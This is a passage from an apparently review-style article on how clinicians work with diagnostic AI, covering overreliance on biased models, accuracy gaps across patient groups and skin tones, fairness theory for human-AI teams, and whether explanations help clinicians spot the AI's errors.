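| AI errors | 10 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| Patients whose diagnosis the clinician learns | 5 | 95 | 100 |
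| AI errors the clinician learns about | 1 | 4.75 | 5.75 |

The AI's overall accuracy is 94.25%, and it would have been 95% without the weak group. Because the difference is so small, it is hard to tell from overall accuracy that the AI is four times as likely to be wrong about patients in that group.

Clinicians learn little more from their own experience. If the AI's error rate in the group is 20%, a clinician who knows the outcomes of five patients from the group has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of seeing no errors. Seeing one error is only weak evidence of a higher error rate, because one error in five is only about twice as likely at a rate of 20% as at 5%, the rate for everyone else.

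More experience helps, but slowly, because the clinician learns only one outcome from the group for every 200 patients. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error in the group, the clinician needs 14 outcomes, or about 2,800 patients. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least three, which might be enough to suggest a pattern, the clinician needs 25 outcomes, or about 5,000 patients. At 2,000 patients a year, that takes two and a half years, by which time the developer may well have updated the software.

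These calculations assume that the clinician is already watching the right group. A clinician who isn't has about six known errors to explain, only one of which is likely to come from the group, and may find a pattern that isn't there. Suppose each patient's record lists 20 unrelated features, each present in a quarter of patients and none connected with the errors. The chance that at least one feature appears in four or more of the six errors is about 54%. The clinician is then more likely to notice a false pattern than the real one.

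Finding the real pattern also raises average accuracy only slightly. If the clinician is right about 85% of the group and takes over all 50 patients, the number of correct diagnoses in the group rises from 40 to 42.5, which removes a quarter of the group's errors. The team's overall accuracy rises from 94.25% to 94.5%, a difference that a study of 1,000 patients would be unlikely to detect.

### Two features, or one that nobody recorded

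An affected group is even harder to find when two features define it. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* cites research in which chest X-ray software underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people with poor access to care, and most often those in more than one of these groups.

Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 patients are over 75 and 200 have a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, and that the 50 patients with both make up the weak group. The AI is wrong about 20% of these 50 and 5% of everyone else, as before. If a clinician considers age alone, the AI's error rate is 8% for older patients (20 errors in 250) and 5% for younger ones. Among the one in ten patients whose diagnosis becomes known, that is about 2 errors in 25 older patients and 4 in 75 younger ones, a difference the clinician could not distinguish from chance.

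If a clinician guessed that age was the problem and took over all 250 older patients, they would diagnose about 212 correctly, compared with 230 for the AI, because the AI is better than the clinician for the 200 who have no device. Bansal and colleagues described this kind of over-general mental model, which here makes the team worse than the AI alone.

If the record doesn't include the feature, the group's 10 errors look like random additions to the other 47 or 48. If it lists the feature for only half of the group, a clinician relying on the record needs to see twice as many patients, about 5,600, for the same 95% chance of seeing one error. Recorded racial and ethnic categories can also be so broad that they conceal communities that an AI systematically underdiagnoses (*Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, 2026).

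Even detailed patient records can omit the features that explain a model's errors. The X-ray collection that Bissoto and colleagues used includes more than 80 features covering patients' backgrounds, illnesses and images. Two of the groups their algorithm found consisted largely of patients with support devices. The model detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one group and 15% in the other, and none of the recorded features explained the difference.

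A clinician who meets the patient can see some things the record omits, such as skin tone or frailty, but a radiologist reading the image in another building usually can't.

### An AI built to fail on older patients

The most direct test of clinicians with this kind of AI used much simpler rules. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. In an online survey, the clinicians worked through nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous failure of breathing. They saw each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was a cause.

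Participants first reviewed two vignettes without AI as a baseline. They then reviewed six with AI advice, followed by one with advice from an imaginary colleague, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. A standard model gave the advice in three of the six AI vignettes, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased gave it in the other three.

*Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the University of Michigan's registration of the trial, describes three biased models. One always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Another always gave a high likelihood of heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third did so for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases and received standard advice on the other two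 diagnoses.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations as well, in the form of heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the AI. For the model biased by age, the heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

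Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased advice did about four times as much harm as the standard advice did good. Most of the harm came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians accepted diagnoses the patients didn't have.

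Heat maps recovered 2.3 of the lost points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so this could be chance. The interval also includes a recovery of more than half the loss, so the result doesn't rule out that heat maps help, but clinicians who saw them still did much worse than clinicians with no AI.

If these effects carried over to a hospital where the biased rule applied to 5% of patients, clinicians' average accuracy would rise by about 2.2 points, but their accuracy for those patients would fall by 11.3 points. The AI would look successful in a trial that reported only the average. Average accuracy would fall only if the rule applied to more than about a fifth of patients.

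### What three biased cases can show

The rule "80 or older means pneumonia" is about as simple as an error boundary can be, and every clinician could see the patient's age. The experiment shows that a simple pattern doesn't protect clinicians by itself, but it hardly tested whether they can learn such patterns.

Each clinician saw only three biased vignettes, and the registration doesn't mention any feedback. If clinicians weren't told the correct diagnosis, those with the age-biased model just saw three older patients whom the AI rated as likely to have pneumonia, which wouldn't seem odd because pneumonia is common in old age. The same AI also gave sensible advice on the other two diagnoses, and on all three in the standard vignettes. The worker who learned Marvin's two-feature rule needed about 45 rounds and was shown the right answer after each one.

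All the clinicians had one clue, their own judgment of the case, and one group also had heat maps. Hullman and colleagues' test is whether a perfectly rational person with the same information could have done better. A person who understood heat maps could have discounted the advice after seeing one highlight the spine, so the clinicians who were shown heat maps missed something useful. Those without heat maps could have avoided the loss by keeping to their own judgment, but they had little reason to think this advice was worse than the standard model's.

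The study is therefore strong evidence of overreliance on an AI that fails on one group, but weak evidence about learning. An experiment on learning would need dozens of cases, with some clinicians told the diagnosis after each one. The survey's other limits are unlikely to explain the 14-point gap between the standard and biased advice. Participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and had no real patients to examine. The vignettes without AI also always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the baseline.

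### Physicians who saw the outcomes

There still seems to be no direct replication of Jabbour's study. The closest later experiments are in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), where physicians did see what happened to their patients. An AI had labelled 30 fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the drug worked equally well in both groups. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

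In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients, for whom the AI had recommended it, and to 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their ratings averaged 51 for the other patients, which was close to correct, but 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group.

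The physicians' own choices helped make the labels look true. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the other. To a physician who kept a rough count of recoveries, the AI's prediction would have seemed correct. To discover the truth, physicians had to compare recovery rates between the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients.

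This can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect: 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" group and 47.2 for the others, when the correct rating for both was zero.

Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been reasonably deferring to the AI rather than failing to learn. The disease and the drug were invented, so physicians had no knowledge of their own to check the AI against and may have assumed that someone had already validated it. The task also differs from Jabbour's because the AI predicted who would respond to treatment instead of making a diagnosis. But these physicians had 60 outcomes, immediate feedback and only one feature to consider, and most still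 believed in a nonexistent difference between groups.

### Relying on the AI more for some patients than for others

People can adjust how much they rely on an AI for different groups of cases when they are told where it is weak. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 online workers, who identified birds, satellite images or fake hotel reviews. The simulated AI was 95% accurate on most cases but only 40% and 20% accurate on two small groups. Some workers saw a message whenever a case belonged to one of these groups, for example that the AI was 20% accurate for this type of case.

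The messages helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. Workers who had the AI but no messages identified these birds less accurately than workers without the AI, and the messages removed this harm. In the task of spotting fake reviews, the messages didn't significantly improve workers' accuracy on the groups where the AI was weak. Workers could have been right 80% of the time in the weaker group by reversing the AI's answer, since each review was either real or fake. The benefit in this task came mainly from the other reviews, where workers who had seen the messages relied more on the AI.

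In both of these tasks, workers with the AI and the messages did significantly better overall than workers without AI, but not significantly better than workers with the AI alone. With satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate, there was no significant overall difference. The workers also didn't have to discover the weak groups or recognise which cases belonged to them, because the messages included this information.

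Clinicians seldom get performance figures for particular patient groups. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved in the United States in which fewer than 19% reported on age subgroups and fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) found that validation studies of radiology products often do not report the age, sex and race of their patients.

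Without figures on the AI's errors in each patient group, clinicians must rely on what they notice, and may react too broadly. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), an interview study in Britain, a biomedical scientist described finding that an AI was missing some cell abnormalities in minority patients. The staff's response was to "double-check everything", which was safe but gave up much of the time the AI might have saved on other patients.

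Clinicians may also rely on stereotypes, distrusting the AI for patients they assume it serves badly. Even a true statement about a group can mislead them. In the tests by Bissoto and colleagues, the model was right about 83% of Black patients and 87% of White patients. A doctor who heard only this might override it more often for Black patients. But the model detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and only 43% in White patients, though it also raised more false alarms for Black patients. The published figures imply that, in both groups, a negative result was right roughly 90% of the time and a positive result a little more than half the time. The doctor would therefore have no good reason to treat the AI's answers differently for the two groups. The model's accuracy was lower for Black patients largely because enlarged hearts were more common among them.

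There is little evidence on whether clinicians do this. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment*, showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both following the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's care and could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. Their scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman, a gain of about 18 points in both cases.

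These physicians didn't seem to take advice more readily for one patient than the other. But with 25 physicians in each group and a single case, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The advice was also mostly good, so the experiment can't show whether physicians would be quicker to accept a wrong answer for one patient than the other.

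## How an evenly accurate AI can still widen gaps between patients

Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians an AI that was wrong about particular patients. Developers can try to prevent this by making an AI equally accurate for every group. The clinicians who use it may still be less accurate for some groups, because their accuracy also depends on how well they judge the AI's advice, and they may judge it better for some patients than for others.

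### Equal accuracy for the AI but not for the team

Suppose an AI is right for 800 of every 1,000 patients with light skin and 800 of every 1,000 with dark skin. A clinician working alone is right for 700 and 650, respectively. Within each group, the AI's errors are independent of the clinician's.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 520 |
| Only the AI right | 240 | 280 |
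| Only the clinician right | 140 | 130 |
| AI's correct answers the clinician adopts | 75% of 240 | 50% of 280 |
| Own correct answers the clinician keeps | 80% of 140 | 60% of 130 |
| Team right | 852 | 738 |

The AI helps both groups, but the gap between them grows from 5 to 11.4 points. If the clinician had judged the advice as well for dark skin as for light, the team would have been right about 834 patients with dark skin, and the gap would have shrunk to 1.8 points.

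If one patient in five has dark skin, the team is right 82.9% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI and 69% for the clinician. This is complementary performance, yet patients with dark skin would do better with the AI alone. A fairness test of the AI alone would not reveal this problem, because the AI is equally accurate for both groups.

### How accurately physicians diagnose light and dark skin

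Skin disease is a good test of this problem because skin tone changes how a disease looks to a physician. The Lyme disease rash, for example, is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but can look brown, black or purple on dark skin.

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care physicians, and some trainees and other doctors, using 364 images of 46 skin diseases. Most images showed one of eight main diseases, and about a third showed dark skin, defined as the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick types. Physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each image. The main results come from the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who recognised an easy first image of acne and completed at least ten images.

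Without AI, dermatologists included the correct diagnosis among those they listed for 38% of images, and primary-care physicians did so for 19%. These scores are low partly because the physicians had only a single photograph and could not question the patient. Across both groups, accuracy was about four percentage points lower on dark skin. For dermatologists alone, the difference was three points and could be due to chance. Their leading diagnoses were five points less accurate on dark skin, which is harder to attribute to chance.

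The gap was much larger for some diseases. Dermatologists' leading diagnoses were 20 points less accurate on dark skin for Lyme disease and 18 points less accurate for atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema. For primary-care physicians, the patients they usually saw seemed to matter. Those who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light.

The errors could affect treatment. Dermatologists recommended a biopsy for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can be fatal, less often when the patient had dark skin. But primary-care physicians were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer a patient with dark skin to a dermatologist, who might correct some of their mistakes.

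Other research mostly also finds that physicians diagnose skin conditions less accurately on dark skin, but the evidence is weak. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of physicians and medical students. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 studies, higher in three and not significantly different in two. Half of the studies tested medical students, and only three measured misdiagnosis in real patients. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

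All 16 studies took place in North America or Europe, and none where most patients have darker skin, so they can't separate the effect of physicians' inexperience with darker skin from any greater difficulty of diagnosing disease on it. Familiarity probably explains some of the gap, because physicians in some studies did at least as well on darker skin when the disease was more common in patients with darker skin, such as lupus and ringworm of the scalp.

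### An AI that helped more on light skin

The physicians in Groh's experiment gave their own diagnoses and then saw an AI's suggestion. They could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it. The researchers told them that the AI was imperfect but not how accurate it was.

Each physician worked with one of two AIs, assigned at random. The first was a real model that was right on 47% of the images. On the eight main diseases, it was right 58% of the time on dark skin and 56% on light skin. The researchers made the second by replacing many of the first AI's wrong answers with correct ones, to imitate a future system. It was right on 84% of all images. On the main diseases, it was right 82% of the time on dark skin and 84% on light skin.

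With the first AI, the share of leading diagnoses that were correct on the main diseases rose from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians. But the primary-care physicians improved more on light skin, and the gap in their accuracy between skin tones grew by five percentage points. In Northwestern University's *Racial bias exists in photo-based medical diagnosis despite AI help* (2024), Groh attributed the bias to how physicians used the AI rather than to the AI itself.

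The gap would have widened somewhat even if the AI had raised accuracy by the same proportion on both skin tones. The primary-care physicians' overall accuracy rose by 69%, and a rise of that size on both would widen a three-point gap to about five points. That accounts for about two of the five points by which the gap actually grew.

Groh and colleagues found no significant widening of the gap for dermatologists. Expertise may protect patients, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the gap grew for primary-care physicians. The AI's effect on the gap in leading diagnoses differed by four points between the two kinds of physician, which could be due to chance. The difference was eight points when any correct diagnosis on the physician's list counted, which is less likely to be due to chance.

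### Why generalists may have gained less on dark skin

Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompts physicians to consider diseases they can't rule out, and that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. In MIT News' *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease when looking at images of darker skin*, Groh says this is because generalists have less experience of how diseases look on different skin tones.

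A physician with this problem might reject a correct suggestion because the rash doesn't look like the textbook picture, or accept a wrong one because nothing in the image rules it out. The results point mainly to rejected correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its wrong suggestion less than 2% of the time. Even if every such case had involved dark skin, this would explain only about half of the five-point increase. Physicians adopted a wrong suggestion more often when their own diagnoses were all wrong, but replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy.

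Primary-care physicians' leading diagnoses were right for only about one image in eight. The AI might also have helped less on dark skin if it was right mainly about the same images, but with so few of them, this can't explain much of the gap.

Researchers could test this explanation with Groh and colleagues' published data. They would compare how often physicians adopted the AI's answer on light and dark skin, using only cases where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. If the explanation is correct, primary-care physicians adopted the AI's answer less often on dark skin, and dermatologists adopted it about equally often on both.

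That comparison still couldn't show that missing knowledge was the cause, since photographs of dark skin might be harder to read. A new experiment could show physicians pictures of the suggested disease and of diseases that resemble it, with some physicians seeing them on dark skin and others on light skin. If missing knowledge is the cause, the pictures of dark skin should narrow the gap more. Asking physicians which diseases they had ruled out before the AI answered would also show whether they had excluded the right one.

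Physicians saw the correct diagnosis and the most common wrong answer after every image, so lack of feedback is not the full explanation. They learned something about the AI from this feedback. On the 236 images where both AIs made the same suggestion, primary-care physicians changed their diagnoses 61% of the time with the more accurate AI and 54% with the other.

But only about three of a physician's first ten images showed dark skin, and those could all be of different diseases. That is too few examples to learn what the diseases look like on dark skin, which is what the physicians needed. Knowing more about the AI's errors would not have helped much either, because the AI was about equally accurate on both skin tones.

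### Dermatologists and the AI's own score

Even with the first AI's help, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were right only 36% of the time on the main diseases, while the AI alone was right 47% of the time on all images and 56% to 58% on those same diseases. Groh and colleagues did not compare the AI with physicians directly because the AI had an easier task. It chose among nine categories, the eight main diseases and "other", while physicians typed their answers without knowing which diseases might appear. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time for the AI and almost never for the physicians.

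Dermatologists would still have scored higher on the main diseases if they had copied every AI suggestion. By that measure they relied on the AI too little, but their caution was reasonable. The AI did well because most of the images showed diseases on its short list, and the dermatologists didn't know that. In a clinic, it could not name most of the diseases patients have.

### Experiments in which the gap barely changed

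Later work suggests that a more accurate AI may not widen the gap. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary-care physicians with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. The AI's accuracy differed by 5.6 percentage points between skin tones. With its help, the share of physicians' leading diagnoses that were correct rose from 11.5% to about 33%, while their accuracy gap between skin tones fell from 4.6 points to 2.9. Neither of the physicians' gaps was statistically significant, so we can't conclude that the AI narrowed the gap.

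Xu and colleagues, who include Groh, report that the gap in the earlier experiment also narrowed with the 84%-accurate AI and widened only with the 47%-accurate one. Accuracy could matter because physicians who followed every suggestion would have the same gap as the AI. An evenly accurate AI that is good enough to follow almost always should therefore bring the groups closer together.

Xu and colleagues also suggest that a less accurate AI gives more wrong advice, which physicians may accept more readily on difficult images, such as those of dark skin. This explanation fits the results less well, because wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of leading diagnoses by only 1.2 points in Groh's experiment and had little effect on the primary-care physicians in Xu's. Physicians who diagnose one image in eight correctly have few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

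A Google study found that gaps in diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups changed little when clinicians used an AI. *Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool* reports that 20 primary-care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners diagnosed 1,047 past cases, some with an AI that was right 63% of the time. With the AI, the physicians' accuracy rose from 48% to 58%. The gap between the groups they diagnosed most and least accurately went from 5.3 to 6.6 percentage points, and the nurse practitioners' gap went from 5.2 to 6.0. Both physicians and nurse practitioners were most accurate on average for Black patients, with and without the AI. The study grouped patients by self-reported race or ethnicity, which is only a rough guide to skin tone.

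In the chest-pain experiment by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4's advice helped physicians equally with the white man and the Black woman, whose medical evidence was equally easy to interpret. We would expect this if the generalists in Groh's experiment had trouble reading the images, rather than being less willing to use good advice for some patients.

### When an AI can never widen the gap

The invented example at the start of this section assumed that the clinician judged advice less well for one group. A developer usually can't know this in advance. In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) ask what properties an AI needs to be safe no matter how people choose to follow its advice. They mainly measure fairness by the true positive rate, which in diagnosis is sensitivity.

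Suppose clinicians detect 70% of cancers in one group and 60% in another, and an AI detects 80% in both. If clinicians follow the AI only for the first group, the gap doubles from 10 points to 20. Ge and colleagues prove that an AI can never widen the gap if and only if its own gap is no larger than the human's and, for every kind of case,

*h*₀ ≤ *a*₀ and *a*₁ ≤ *h*₁.

Here *h* and *a* are the chances that the human and the AI give a positive answer. 0 marks the group with the lower sensitivity, and 1 marks the group with the higher. In the example, the AI would have to detect at least 60% of cancers in the second group but no more than 70% in the first. If clinicians already treated both groups equally, an AI would qualify only if it gave positive answers at exactly the same rates as they do.

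This guarantee isn't worth having in diagnosis, because it rules out finding more cancers in the first group. Ge and colleagues draw their examples mainly from courts, where a lower rate of positive decisions may be acceptable. They cite research in Virginia, where judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high risk scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. A hospital would do better to accept an AI that could widen the gap, then measure the team's results in each group and help clinicians where they use the advice badly.

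### Whether every group can gain

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show that complementary performance can conflict with fairness. They divide cases into kinds. Within each kind, the human's expected error is constant, and so is the AI's. They assume that the team's error on each kind lies between the human's and the AI's.

Under these assumptions, a team that beats both the human and the AI overall can't improve on the unaided human for every kind of case. The team's error on each kind of case lies between the human's and the AI's, so the team could improve on the human for every kind only if the AI were better than the human on every kind. But then the team's error would never be lower than the AI's, and the team could not beat the AI overall.

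In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease, and two kinds of case are equally common. The figures are average errors in grades.

| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Second kind | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team beats both members overall and almost eliminates the gap between the two kinds of case, but it does worse than the doctor alone on the second kind. In another example where the team beats both members, the gap grows, from 0.80 for the human and 0.83 for the AI to 0.84 for the team.

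Donahue and colleagues also identify a condition under which the team's gap can't exceed the larger of its members' gaps. The condition is met when the human is at least as good as the AI on either the kind of case the team handles best or the kind it handles worst, and the AI is at least as good as the human on the other. The example where the gap grew didn't meet this condition, because the AI was better on both.

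A team can achieve complementary performance without making patients with dark skin, or any other patient group, worse off. Each group normally includes some cases better suited to the clinician and some better suited to the AI. In the invented example, a clinician who judged the AI's advice equally well for both skin tones would have been right about 852 patients with light skin and 834 with dark skin. In both groups, that is more than either the clinician or the AI got right alone. Some patients would still have lost a correct diagnosis because the clinician followed the AI when it was wrong.

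## Whether explanations, warnings and training reveal the AI's weak spots

Clinicians who can't work out where an AI fails might do better if they were told. Developers can have the AI explain its answers, or they can describe the cases it gets wrong, train its users, or publish its accuracy for each patient group. These remedies are meant to improve the user's mental model of the AI, but a remedy can raise a team's accuracy without doing that.

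Suppose an AI is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and a clinician follows 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a remedy raises both rates by ten percentage points, the clinician follows 90 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. The team gets at least 80 more patients right, even though the clinician now rejects 30 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 40. A clinician who had learned where the AI fails would follow more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Studies have to report the two rates separately to distinguish this learning from a general increase in trust.

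### Explaining reviews and exam questions

For their 2021 experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which people and AI were about equally accurate, so blind agreement would not pay.

The study recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In the first, workers decided whether each of 50 beer reviews was mostly positive or negative. The second was the same but with book reviews. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The AI scored 84%, 84% and 65%.

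Workers on the review tasks learned the correct answer after each review and earned 5 cents for each one they judged correctly. They also earned a bonus if they scored above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the AI.

One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The first gave reasons for only the AI's top answer, and the second gave reasons for its top two. The third, called adaptive, gave reasons for the top answer and added reasons for the second only when the AI's confidence was low.

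For the reviews, the researchers explained the AI's predictions by highlighting words with LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. Because such highlights can be confusing, one researcher also picked out convincing phrases by hand for some groups. For the LSAT questions, people wrote all the explanations, in no more than two sentences each.

Workers who saw only the AI's answer and confidence scored 89% on the beer reviews, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for workers without help. The teams also outscored both the AI alone and the unaided workers on the other two tasks. But no form of explanation produced a significantly higher score than confidence alone on any task. On the beer reviews, for example, workers who saw an explanation supporting the AI's top answer scored 88%.

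The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer made workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Such an explanation supports the AI's answer whether or not it is correct, so it is persuasive in both cases. On the book reviews, however, workers corrected somewhat more of the AI's errors when they saw the explanation. Most of those errors were on reviews that people found easy, which may have made the bad arguments easier to recognise.

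The AI's confidence was a better guide to where it failed. On each review task, 7 of its 8 errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. A worker who accepted its answers on the other 25 and judged the doubtful ones alone, with the 82% accuracy of unaided workers, would score 89%, which is what the beer group averaged. The match may be a coincidence, since the doubtful reviews could have been harder than the rest, but some workers described using this strategy. In a sample of 409 written comments, 90 people mentioned using the AI's confidence, and about a quarter of them gave a threshold below which they distrusted it. Only 17 mentioned using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they used them to read faster.

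The adaptive explanations led workers to agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but did not significantly raise their accuracy. Workers who doubt the AI still have to find the right answer, and warnings based on its confidence can't catch the errors it makes confidently. Still, on the beer reviews, 70% of workers who saw the handwritten version rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A hospital that chose explanations by staff preference could easily pick one that doesn't help its staff.

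### Explanations for clinicians

Clinicians, unlike workers judging beer reviews, have specialist knowledge to check an explanation against, so they might make better use of one, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on testing language models as a source of second opinions, cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors.

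The timing of an explanation also matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before judging the case themselves. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

A larger experiment seems at first to contradict this. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

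Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

Their figures for wrong advice do not support that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain format. The reasoning seems to have helped in other ways. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 80%, so the radiologists who saw that reasoning had better advice to follow. They also accepted correct diagnoses with faulty explanations more often, 94% of the time compared with 81%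 in the plain format.

Spitzer and colleagues found that the group shown step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, this reasoning had no significant effect. The AI alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

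The list of five diagnoses had a worse effect. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it between 63% and 80% of the time, although a list of alternatives might be expected to encourage doubt. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other diagnoses.

Explanations of a whole model may be more useful than explanations of single answers. Bansal and colleagues cite a model of pneumonia deaths that was simple enough for medical experts to inspect. The experts saw that it treated a history of asthma as a sign of lower risk, and suspected that it had learned a misleading pattern. With that knowledge, a doctor can tell which patients' predictions to distrust without having to discover the problem while treating them.

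### Showing what each source of evidence suggests

Another way to make an AI more transparent is to show the separate assessments behind its answer. A medical AI might assess both a scan and a patient's record, and a clinician who could see that the two assessments conflicted might check the case more carefully.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by asking 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw the photographs, the technical details and an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Some also saw its verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone, and some saw written explanations.

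The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the two separate verdicts agreed and when they conflicted. The table gives the two rates needed to tell better judgment from greater trust.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
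| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by five points from the first row to the last. Participants followed right advice about 10 points more often and wrong advice about 8 points more often, so they trusted the AI more without getting noticeably better at recognising its errors. The accuracy gain alone could have been mistaken for a success for transparency. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict.

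More trust raised accuracy only because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right about only 30% of the cars in some group, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy for that group by about three percentage points. In a hospital, richer advice could therefore raise average accuracy while harming the patients for whom the AI is least accurate.

The separate verdicts increased trust when they agreed and did not change it when they conflicted. Participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative in this experiment, and it is sensible to find two matching assessments reassuring. But by the same logic, conflicting assessments should have made them more doubtful.

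The explanations were somewhat less harmful than the separate verdicts. Averaged over both ways of showing the advice, the explanations raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that participants rejected fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict implies about the AI's reliability.

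### Finding weak spots and describing them

A description of a weak spot covers a type of case, such as fractures near a metal plate, and gives the AI's accuracy on it. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated both finding and describing weak spots, then taught users the results in a set of lessons called onboarding.

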